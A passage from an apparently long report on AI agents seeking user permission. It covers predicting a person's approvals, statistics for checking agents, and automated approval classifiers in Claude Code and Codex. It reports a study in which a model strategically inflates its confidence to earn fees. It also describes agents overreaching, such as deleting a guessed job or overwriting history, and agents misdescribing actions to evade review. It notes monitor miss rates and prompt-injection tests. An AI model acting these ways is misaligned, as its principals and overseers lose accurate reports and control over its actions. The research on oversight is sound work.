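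When the agents did ask, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval. The agents took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. But another 107 questions offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, and a plain yes often failed to settle them. A predictor that only estimates whether Ruth would say yes or no could not properly answer those questions either.

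Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy determined the right answer, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their mistakes therefore seem to come from instructions that leave the answer open, which are the cases that call for a predictor. DelegationBench can't show how well a model would do for a particular person, because the students were judging invented scenarios for an imaginary user. The students also disagreed fairly often. When two of them agreed, the third gave the same answer only 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the student.

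### Agents that gain from sounding sure

An agent may misreport its confidence even when it knows how likely it is to be right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. In each of two rounds, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

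Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that an agent trying to maximise its fees could always earn more by misreporting. If the user believed every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could falsely claim high confidence and earn the fee without harming its reputation.

They then gave the agent's role to a language model, gpt-oss-120b. They told it that it was a strategic agent and that its reports need not be true. They also gave it its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so it did not have to estimate it. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported, she could not recover 71% of that loss, because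 the reports no longer distinguished well between easy and hard tasks.

The model also overstated its confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers also halved inside the game, which makes the reports harder to correct by recalibration.

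The instructions all but encouraged the model to bluff, so the 56% is weak evidence of how often agents now on sale do so. But a developer could create a similar incentive by accident. If an assistant is rewarded for finishing tasks with few interruptions, it gains by reporting that Ruth would surely approve. The estimate of *p* should therefore come from a component that is not rewarded when the action goes ahead, and the developer should test that estimate against Ruth's actual answers.

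### Which questions users object to

How much a question burdens a person also depends on whether it makes sense to them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model sorted the posts by what mattered to the user and whether the user got it. Users got what mattered to them in 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did its tasks, but in only 29.4% of those about supervising it.

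Users complained when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked where they couldn't answer, but seldom simply about being asked for approval. One user wanted to know how to stop a Mac Mini from requesting permission for things they had just told it to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand.

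Ma and colleagues distinguish these requests from two kinds of oversight that users found easier to tolerate. One is a limit that the user sets before the work starts, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". The other is a record that the user can read afterwards. Neither requires the user to answer unexpected questions during a task.

The figures describe posts by early adopters, some of whom may have posted many times, and the account of what users disliked about approvals comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts. Still, the complaints fit the cost rule. If Ruth has just approved a step, *p* is close to 1, so asking again takes up her time and prevents almost no mistakes. A question she never sees prevents no mistakes and holds up the task while the assistant waits.

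Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval remain valid within the scope the user gave it, and that the agent request approval through the channel it already uses to reach the user. Deciding the scope is the difficult part, as it was with Matt Robb's permission for Marketplace messages. An assistant that remembers Ruth's approvals should ask again when something that affects *p* or *L* has changed, such as the recipient, the amount or whether she can undo the action.

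## What a wrong prediction shows and how it is used

Suppose the model predicts that Ruth will let an agent send an email, but she refuses. The model may be wrong about her preferences, but she may also have pressed the wrong button, changed her mind since last week, or read a misleading description of the email. The right response depends on which of these happened.

The system can find out because Ruth is a real person who can answer questions. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* gives this as a reason to train language models to predict what their users would do with more time or resources, instead of training them to play a helpful assistant. If a model predicts the story a user would write in an afternoon, the user can write the story and compare, whereas no fact settles how an imaginary assistant would behave. The essay acknowledges that the right answer becomes less clear as the imagined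 situation becomes stranger, for example when a user spends a year on the perfect email to a manager.

Checking a prediction of what Ruth would press now requires asking her one question. Checking a prediction of what she would conclude after an hour with her bank statements takes an hour of her time, and there is no practical way to check a prediction of what she would want after years of reflection.

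### Testing the predictor and testing the agent

Comparing the predicted answer with Ruth's actual answer tests the predictor. An overseer can also test the agent by comparing its action with the predicted answer, but that test is only as reliable as the predictor. The two tests are easy to confuse because a log may record a mismatch in either one as a disagreement.

Suppose the assistant proposes to forward an invoice to Ruth's accountant, and the predictor predicts that she will refuse. The software flags the action and asks Ruth, who approves it. If the software counts that flag against the assistant, it penalizes the assistant for the predictor's mistake. Assuming Ruth's answers reflect what she wants, there are four possible outcomes.

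| Predicted answer | Ruth's answer | Predictor | Agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Right | Wanted |
| Allow | Refuse | Wrong | Unwanted, with no flag |
| Refuse | Allow | Wrong | Wanted, with a false flag |
| Refuse | Refuse | Right | Unwanted, with a correct flag |

False flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unwanted, and the predictor correctly classifies 90% of the unwanted actions and 90% of the wanted ones. It flags 18 of the 20 unwanted actions, but also 98 of the 980 wanted ones. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are right. For at least half the flags to be right, the predictor could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 980 wanted actions, or about 1.8%.

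The flags are still a good guide to what Ruth should read, because she would find 18 of the 20 unwanted actions by reading 116 actions instead of 1,000. But the number of flags is a poor measure of how often the agent does something unwanted. An agent that never did anything unwanted would still get 100 flags. If the number of unwanted actions doubled to 40, the flags would rise only from 116 to 132, and chance alone typically moves the count by about ten.

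A developer who knew the predictor's exact error rates could calculate from the 116 flags that 20 actions were unwanted. But if the predictor wrongly flagged 9% of wanted actions instead of 10%, the same 116 flags would mean that 32 were unwanted. The developer needs some of Ruth's actual answers to find out which rate is right.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch has at least five possible causes, and each has its own test.

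| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor misjudged Ruth | Ask her again later, without showing the prediction or her first answer | She gives the same answer |
| Ruth made a slip | Ask her again later in the same way | She reverses her answer |
| Her preference changed | Compare her recent answers to similar requests with older ones | Her answers shift at some point and stay shifted |
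| She and the predictor had different information | Give both the same facts | The mismatch disappears |
| The agent's account misled her | Show her the full record of what the agent did | She changes her answer |

Asking the person again after a mismatch works well if slips are fairly rare. Suppose the predictor is right about Ruth's settled preference 90% of the time and she slips on 5% of prompts. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the prediction and her answer differ in 14% of cases, and about a third of those mismatches come from her slips. If the system asks about each mismatch again and she changes her answer, her first answer was the slip nine times in ten. Asking again fails if the same confusing wording misleads her both times, or if she remembers her first answer and repeats it.

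Unless people are asked the same questions more than once, the developer can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the predictor. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) makes this point about the Twin-2K-500 digital twins, which tended to do worse on questions that people themselves answered inconsistently. Some of what looks like predictor error is therefore variation that no predictor could remove.

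Close calls have the same effect when a model predicts a group's judgements. Deep Funding divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, depends on. Expert jurors compare projects in pairs, and models predict their judgements. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 of these comparisons. When two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same project 89% of the time if the projects came from a varied list, but only 63% of the time if they came from a list of similarly important ones. If every pair on the harder list had split the jurors in the same proportion, even a perfect model of the group would have matched an individual juror only about 75% of the time. Jurors who took longer did not clearly judge better, although the analysis inferred thinking time from the gaps between votes. Ruth's slow answers may also be no more reliable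 than her quick ones, unless she used the time to learn something.

*Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of a later tool for collecting these judgements, describes a case where a model and a person disagreed because they had different information. An AI model had estimated how much one project owed to each piece of software it used. One of the project's maintainers argued that one item deserved much more weight because of upcoming work, which the model had no information about. Retraining on that answer alone would not help much, because the model would still lack information about future plans. Similarly, if Ruth refuses to send a client a discount because of a phone call that morning, the predictor needs information about the call.

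A misleading account from the agent is more serious, and it may not show up in the mismatch rate. Suppose the assistant describes an action as "tidying the shared folder" when it would delete a client's files. If the predictor reads the full record and Ruth reads only the description, a mismatch may expose the problem. But if both read only the description, they will probably agree that the action is fine. So Ruth should sometimes see the full record even when her answer matched the prediction.

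A surprising answer may also come from someone else. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest to predict how a funding round would divide $1.5 million among projects. It recommends that organisers look for fake accounts or a biased committee when a project receives far more than the models predicted. Similarly, if an approval for a large transfer comes from Ruth's phone when the model predicted with high confidence that she would refuse, someone else may be using her phone.

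The retrospective also suggests that organisers could use the winning model's allocation in place of a vote that they suspect of manipulation, provided that rules stop them from picking whichever list favours their associates. An assistant should not be able to replace a person's answer with a prediction in this way. If it could treat Ruth's refusal as an approval whenever the refusal looked odd and the model predicted that she would approve, her refusals would no longer bind it. When her answer looks strange, the assistant has good reason to pause and confirm it with her.

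### Correcting the predictor

The cause of a wrong prediction determines what the system should learn from it. If the predictor misjudged Ruth, her answer is a useful training example. If she answered by mistake, the system should leave that answer out, and if her preference changed, it should give her older answers less weight. If the agent misled her, retraining on her answer would teach the predictor to approve whatever the agent describes attractively.

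A developer can also correct predictions without retraining the language model. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SYN-DIGITS* on film ratings from 500 people. They gave each person's digital twin that person's ratings of one set of films and had it rate 250 others. For each of the 250 films in turn, they hid everyone's real ratings and then predicted them.

1. They used the twins' ratings to learn how opinions of that film related to opinions of the other 249.
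2. They applied the same relationship to each person's real ratings of the other films.

Correcting the twins' predictions raised their average correlation with people's real ratings from 0.349 to 0.516. When Fan and colleagues instead put the real ratings used for the correction in the language model's prompt, the correlation reached only 0.406. The twins were often wrong about how much a person would like a film, but they were more accurate about which films appeal to the same people.

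This could help with requests that Ruth has never faced. If twins that refuse to share payslips also tend to refuse access to bank records, Ruth's own refusal to share payslips would lower the predicted chance that she allows access to her bank records. This would work less well if her reasons for refusing were unusual, because the link between the two refusals comes from the twins.

Whichever method the developer uses, an answer that was used to train the predictor is no longer a fair test of it. Ye and colleagues recommend cross-fitting in such cases, which means training on one part of the answers, testing on the rest, and then swapping the two parts. A simpler option is to set aside some of Ruth's answers for testing only.

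### Estimating how often the agent goes wrong

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and the predictor judges 95% of them acceptable to the principal. The principal checks 200 of them, chosen at random. For those 200, the predictor's figure is 94%, but the principal finds only 90% acceptable. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sources:

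estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (actual − predicted) over the checked cases

An acceptable action counts as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0. The predictions average 95% over everything the agent did, but in the few cases checked against real answers, they were four points too high on average. Subtracting this bias gives an estimate of 91%.

The precision depends on how often the two answers differ. Suppose there were 12 mismatches among the 200 cases. In ten of them the predictor was too generous, and in two it was too strict, which gives the four-point difference. The variance of (actual − predicted) is then

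12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584,

and the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(0.0584/200), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 200 human answers alone would give an estimate of 90% with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 points. The principal would have to check about 308 actions to match the combined method's precision without the predictor.

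A poor predictor can make things worse. With 20 mismatches instead of 12, and the same four-point difference, the standard error would be 2.2 points, slightly more than without the predictor. A refined version called PPI++ therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × average prediction over all cases + average of (actual − λ × predicted) over the checked cases

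The software chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Setting λ = 0 ignores the predictor, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. With 12 mismatches, the best λ is about 0.78. The estimate becomes 90.8%, and the standard error falls only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.67 points.

This kind of estimate is useful for deciding how much freedom an agent should have. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant send routine emails without asking as long as no more than 5% of them are unwanted. The predictor's raw figure of 95% acceptable would just meet that limit. The corrected figure puts the unwanted share at about 9%, with a margin of error of roughly 6% to 12%, so the assistant should go back to saving drafts until new checks show an improvement.

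An average is too coarse for judging rare but seriously harmful actions. A single confirmed payment to the wrong person is enough reason to require approval for payments, whatever the overall rate. Evidence that the agent misdescribed its actions should also count for more than an ordinary unwanted action, because it makes the agent's other descriptions less trustworthy.

### When predictions save few human answers

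The saving can be much smaller than in the example above. Wang and colleagues, who studied digital twins as a replacement for survey answers, give an upper limit. Even unlimited predictions can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. In the example with 12 mismatches, ρ is about 0.62, so the limit is about 38%.

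Wang and colleagues applied this test to 12 behavioural experiments from Twin-2K-500. Each experiment compared two groups of people who saw different versions of a question. The twins could replace any human answers only if they predicted who would answer higher or lower than others in the same group. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260, which limits the reduction in variance to 6.7%, or about what a researcher would gain from surveying 7% more people.

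They then considered a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed, and tested whether twins could make up for the missing 10%. This would require a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.316, which none of the 12 experiments reached. In 500 simulated attempts per experiment, the twins never made up the shortfall. When the researchers planned for a much smaller study, the twins occasionally did, in at most 17.8% of attempts.

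The twins' averages showed little about how well they predicted individual answers. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the groups differed by 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, so the twins seemed to behave much like people. But their correlation with individual answers was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

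Many of these experiments had no obvious connection with the information the twins had about people, so Wang and colleagues added an easier test. They had six models predict how American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and how they thought the other side would rate them. Each person's own party is clearly relevant to these ratings. The best average correlation was 0.222, from GPT-5.4, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%.

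Human answers did correct the averages. GPT-5.4's estimates of how much each party exaggerated the other's hostility differed from the human results by about 26 points before correction, 15 points after correction with 25 human answers, and under 4 points with 500. One of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, stayed about 29 points away however many answers it received.

A permission predictor given Ruth's past decisions should do better on routine requests than these twins did on new experiments. But the developer has to measure the correlation between its predictions and her answers before reducing the number of checks. A predictor that approves everything can be highly accurate when Ruth approves most requests, but its predictions never vary, so they have no correlation with her answers and can't reduce the number she has to give.

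### Where to spend scarce checks

Ye and colleagues studied how to divide a limited number of human answers among many tasks. For Ruth, the tasks could be kinds of action, such as payments, emails and calendar entries. Let *w* be the importance of an accurate estimate for one kind of action, *c* the cost of each check, and *A* the variance that remains in Ruth's answers after the best use of the predictions. The number of checks *n* should then be in proportion to

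√(*wA*/*c*).

The square root keeps the division from becoming too lopsided. If accuracy about payments matters 25 times as much to Ruth as accuracy about calendar entries, and the two are otherwise alike, payments should get five times as many checks. Of 60 checks a month, 50 would go to payments and 10 to calendar entries.

Nobody knows *A* in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method learns it as the answers arrive.

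1. It collects a few answers for every kind of action. In their experiments, it started with three.
2. It estimates *A* for each kind, and adds an allowance that is larger where it has fewer answers.
3. It spends the next check where *wA*/(*cn*²) is highest, using the raised estimate of *A*.
4. It updates the estimates and repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

Three answers can easily agree by luck, so without the allowance, the system might rate the predictor as perfectly accurate on Ruth's emails and rarely check another one.

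In a simulation with 100 tasks, this method needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human answers than dividing them evenly among the tasks to reach the same accuracy. On 68 real questions from Twin-2K-500, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The twins were little help on these questions. For 21 of them, the twins predicted the same answer for everybody, which gave no information about who would answer differently. When Ye and colleagues varied importance, cost and difficulty together, their method's error was up to 40% lower than with an even division. An assistant's actions probably differ in importance more than survey questions do, so the gain could be larger for Ruth.

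The square-root rule makes estimates of average error more precise. It isn't a way to find a rare fault among actions that look routine, and it doesn't replace the cost rule for deciding whether to ask before a particular action. Ruth's checks may have to serve all three purposes.

### Choosing among rival predictors

A developer can let several predictors compete and use real answers to choose among them, instead of repairing one. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has promoted a version of this in which AI does the work and humans steer it. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by the head of an Ethereum Foundation programme on AI and public goods, illustrates it with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher on her 100 supplies the grades for the rest. The models'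 builders don't know which assignments she graded, so their models have to do well on all 1,000.

The post imagines companies where executives make some decisions themselves, and only models that predict those decisions well gain influence over other decisions. It links this to Christiano's definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. But accurate predictions don't show that a model is trying to do this. A model with other aims could predict equally well, and would have a reason to do so if accuracy gave it influence.

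Deep Funding is the main practical test. In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Builders entered 30 models in the contest, and the organisers used the winner's predictions to divide the money. The same comparisons settled a prediction market, where traders bet over $10,000 on their forecasts of the experts' judgements. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers then set up a $350,000 round in which market prices would determine how much each of 98 projects received.

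These results show that such a contest can be run, but they are weak evidence that the winning model divides money well. The earlier contest to predict the $1.5 million round is better evidence of accuracy, because the real allocations were available for every project. The choice of model mattered a great deal in that contest. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports an error of 0.016 for the best of the 11 models and 0.034 for the worst, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing.

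Choosing the predictor with the highest test score also makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten predictors are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors. In a test on 200 cases, the best will score about 93% on average just by luck. Ruth's developer should therefore retest the winner on new answers before relying on its score.

The problem is worse when competitors can see the answers. In a later Deep Funding contest, builders had to divide credit among the software that each of 83 projects uses. The public leaderboard covered only three projects, and the organisers published the jurors' answers for those three before the contest ended. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas copied those answers and found that the error could fall almost to zero, which doesn't show how well a model would predict the other 80. Ash, another contestant in the thread, built a general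 model that scored 0.36, where lower is better, and did nearly as well on projects left out of its tuning. Ash then studied the published answers, wrote prompts that explained the first model's mistakes, and reached 0.075. When Anas and Ash wrote, the organisers had not yet scored the entries on answers they had kept private.

The human answers were not independent of the predictions either. The jurors' app filled in AI-generated figures for them to adjust, and Anas treated those figures as the best guide to the final answers because most jurors would probably change only a few. When jurors compared projects, the app also showed an AI recommendation. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that jurors found such help useful. There was good reason to offer it, since in the first phase jurors had disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher and had overstated the differences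 between projects about threefold. But if jurors start from a model's figures, their agreement with that model is weak evidence that it is right. Ruth's app could give her background facts but hide the predicted answer until she has given her own.

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta separate a juror's score into the project's true value, the jurors' bias and random noise. A trader who knows the jurors' bias will profit by predicting it too, so the paper suggests keeping the jurors' identities secret during trading. Ruth's predictor can't avoid this problem, because it needs information about whose answers it is predicting. If she habitually approves anything labelled "urgent", the most accurate predictor will learn to do the same.

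The same design saves effort by mainly checking projects whose prices swing widely or whose value someone disputes. Anyone can pay for a check, and Yeung and colleagues hope this will deter manipulation, so that people rarely need to pay for one. Overseeing an agent would still require random checks, because nobody disputes an error they haven't noticed.

Finding people to do the checking was harder than building the models. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that about 20 jurors completed the full process in roughly three months, even though Buterin had shared the announcement. The best answers came when an organiser sat down with a project's maintainer, and the paper recommends making participation a condition of receiving money. Simulated jurors would be a poor substitute. When the tool's developer had a language model imitate the ten most active jurors to generate the app's recommendations,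 the model tended to pick option A and to give round figures such as "five times as valuable". Ruth has more reason to answer, because the assistant acts for her, but she will still skip questions in a busy week. If the system has few recent answers from her, it should give the assistant less freedom until she supplies more.

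## Automated approval in agents now in use

Most automated approvers now on sale estimate what a user's instructions permit, using rules that are largely the same for every customer, rather than predicting how that particular user would answer. The best documented is auto mode in Claude Code, where a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In recent versions, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

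### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each proposed action through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter.

1. The user's own "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules decide the actions they match.
2. Actions that only read go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a few protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most typed commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project folder.
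4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user.

Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic found that in June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written "allow" rules for typed commands, many of them broad enough to permit almost anything. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automated check, many users' agents would therefore run commands unchecked.

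The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the commands the agent has issued. It does not read the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that hostile text on a web page could influence it. If an agent described deleting a client's files as "tidying the shared folder", the description would not affect the classifier's decision, because the classifier would see the deletion command but not the description.

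Anthropic also tested other inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at recognising overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The review has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and any action it clears goes ahead. If it flags an action, it reviews it again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect on its employees' ordinary actions, on real cases of overreach from their sessions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

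| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. At these rates, an assistant that took 400 harmless actions a day would have 34 blocked by mistake with the first stage alone, and one or two with both. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to reduce interruptions.

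After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the waiting action, auto mode resumes. Unlike the cost rule for deferral, this limit depends only on the number of blocks, so an action the classifier was barely confident about can go ahead without the user knowing.

### One rulebook for nearly everyone

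Auto mode's prediction target is closest to authorisation. The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that customers can edit: the places it should trust, the kinds of action it should block, and the exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts little beyond the project the user is working on. The standard list of actions to block includes destroying files irreversibly, sending sensitive data outside, and skipping a safety check.

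Under the template, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched for jobs with similar names, picked the closest match and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the user had not identified that job and it could have belonged to a colleague.

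The classifier also uses what the user says during a session. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the classifier blocks uploads that it would otherwise allow. The agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that some condition has been met. To give permission, the user must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers one action only. Long sessions can drop old messages, so Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for a restriction that must always hold.

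Unlike Hedwig's personal predictor, auto mode does not learn a user's habits. A user who keeps approving the same routine action has to write an exception for it. Two people who would answer the same request differently therefore get the same decision unless one of them has stated a preference. The advantage is that careless approvals don't make the classifier more permissive.

### Why approval clicks are a poor target

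A model trained to imitate Claude Code users' clicks could match their choices 97% of the time by approving everything, but it would never stop the agent. The 39% of plans that the same users reject are more informative. Some of those rejections may only be requests for changes, since users can choose to keep planning, but even so, people who approve nearly every prompt often want something different from what the agent proposes. Ruth's predictor could learn more from a few plans she had sent back than from hundreds of prompts she had approved.

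Some software practitioners admit that they make these clicks without much attention. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a predictor could reasonably give more weight to clicks on those requests.

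People's clicks can also contradict what they said they wanted. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, a participant who then set standing rules faced a prompt for an overreaching action to which they had earlier answered "never". They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but a model trained only on the clicks would have no record of their earlier objections.

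### The classifier compared with people

In an August 2026 Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed level.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

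A perfect predictor of the testers' clicks would have stopped 143 of the commands. A system that required approval from both this predictor and the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully than the testers did, and would know better which files mattered. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also gives no rate of mistaken refusals, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

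Evidence from real work also favors automated approval. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because the data cover only flagged sessions, they also don't measure how common such harm is overall.

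The 52 real cases of overreach are a harder test than the obviously dangerous commands. They come from Anthropic employees' sessions, and in each case either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set may also leave out the subtlest overreach, because someone had to notice each case for it to be included.

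In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it gave too much weight to an earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The models in DelegationBench also did worse when the instructions didn't settle the answer.

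Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 17% comes from an earlier version, and the company has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. A two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped guide those changes. The miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but no equivalent figure for real overreach was reported alongside it.

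### An experiment where people made the final decision

Yan's experiment, which was independent of the companies that sell these agents, compared automated review with per-action approval and standing rules among 113 people from outside the software industry. Its results were less favourable to automated review.

| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Time per person | Overreach blocked |
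|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The standing rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

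The rules themselves let little overreach through. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while those who decided on every action approved 40%. The reason is unclear. People with standing rules saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", so the two percentages cover somewhat different people and actions. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The group felt no less in control than the others.

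Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never," a rule that would have blocked both attempts to read private information. None of the simulated tasks required that information, so the rule would not have interfered with them.

Per-action approval did 5.7 points better than automated review at blocking overreach, but Yan gives no interval for the difference. A rough calculation from the counts, allowing for correlation between each person's decisions, gives a range from 17 points in favour of per-action approval to 6 points in favour of automated review. The experiment is therefore too imprecise to show which blocks more overreach.

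Yan's result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's classifier can block an action, while Yan's automated reviewer could only allow it or refer it to the participant. The reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, and the participants then let nearly half of the overreach through. If the reviewer had blocked those ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

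The human decisions also differed. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they ruled on every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language about everyday matters. Much of the overreach was also mild. In the group that ruled on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Many people would welcome the phone call, but Yan counted it as overreach because it went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, faced commands that were dangerous whatever the task.

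### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a second agent reviews the request in the user's place. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change in who reviews requests.

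Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

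With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox had already removed the need for the other 9,280. A sandbox would help less with Ruth's assistant. A coding agent can do most of its work on local files, but sending an email or paying a bill immediately affects someone else, and those are the actions Ruth most needs to control.

Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Trębacz and colleagues measured this against requests that users had approved, and treat it as a sign of usability, not safety. To test safety, they used invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by moving data where the user had not intended or doing something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3% of them. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17%, but Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, so the figures don't show which product is better.

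One comparison tested OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode on the same cases. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent harm its user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% with no restrictions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test could hardly measure what auto mode's classifier added. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review soon after the test.

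Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and they recommend other monitoring for a model that might be hiding its intentions.

### Purchases, messages and consumer agents

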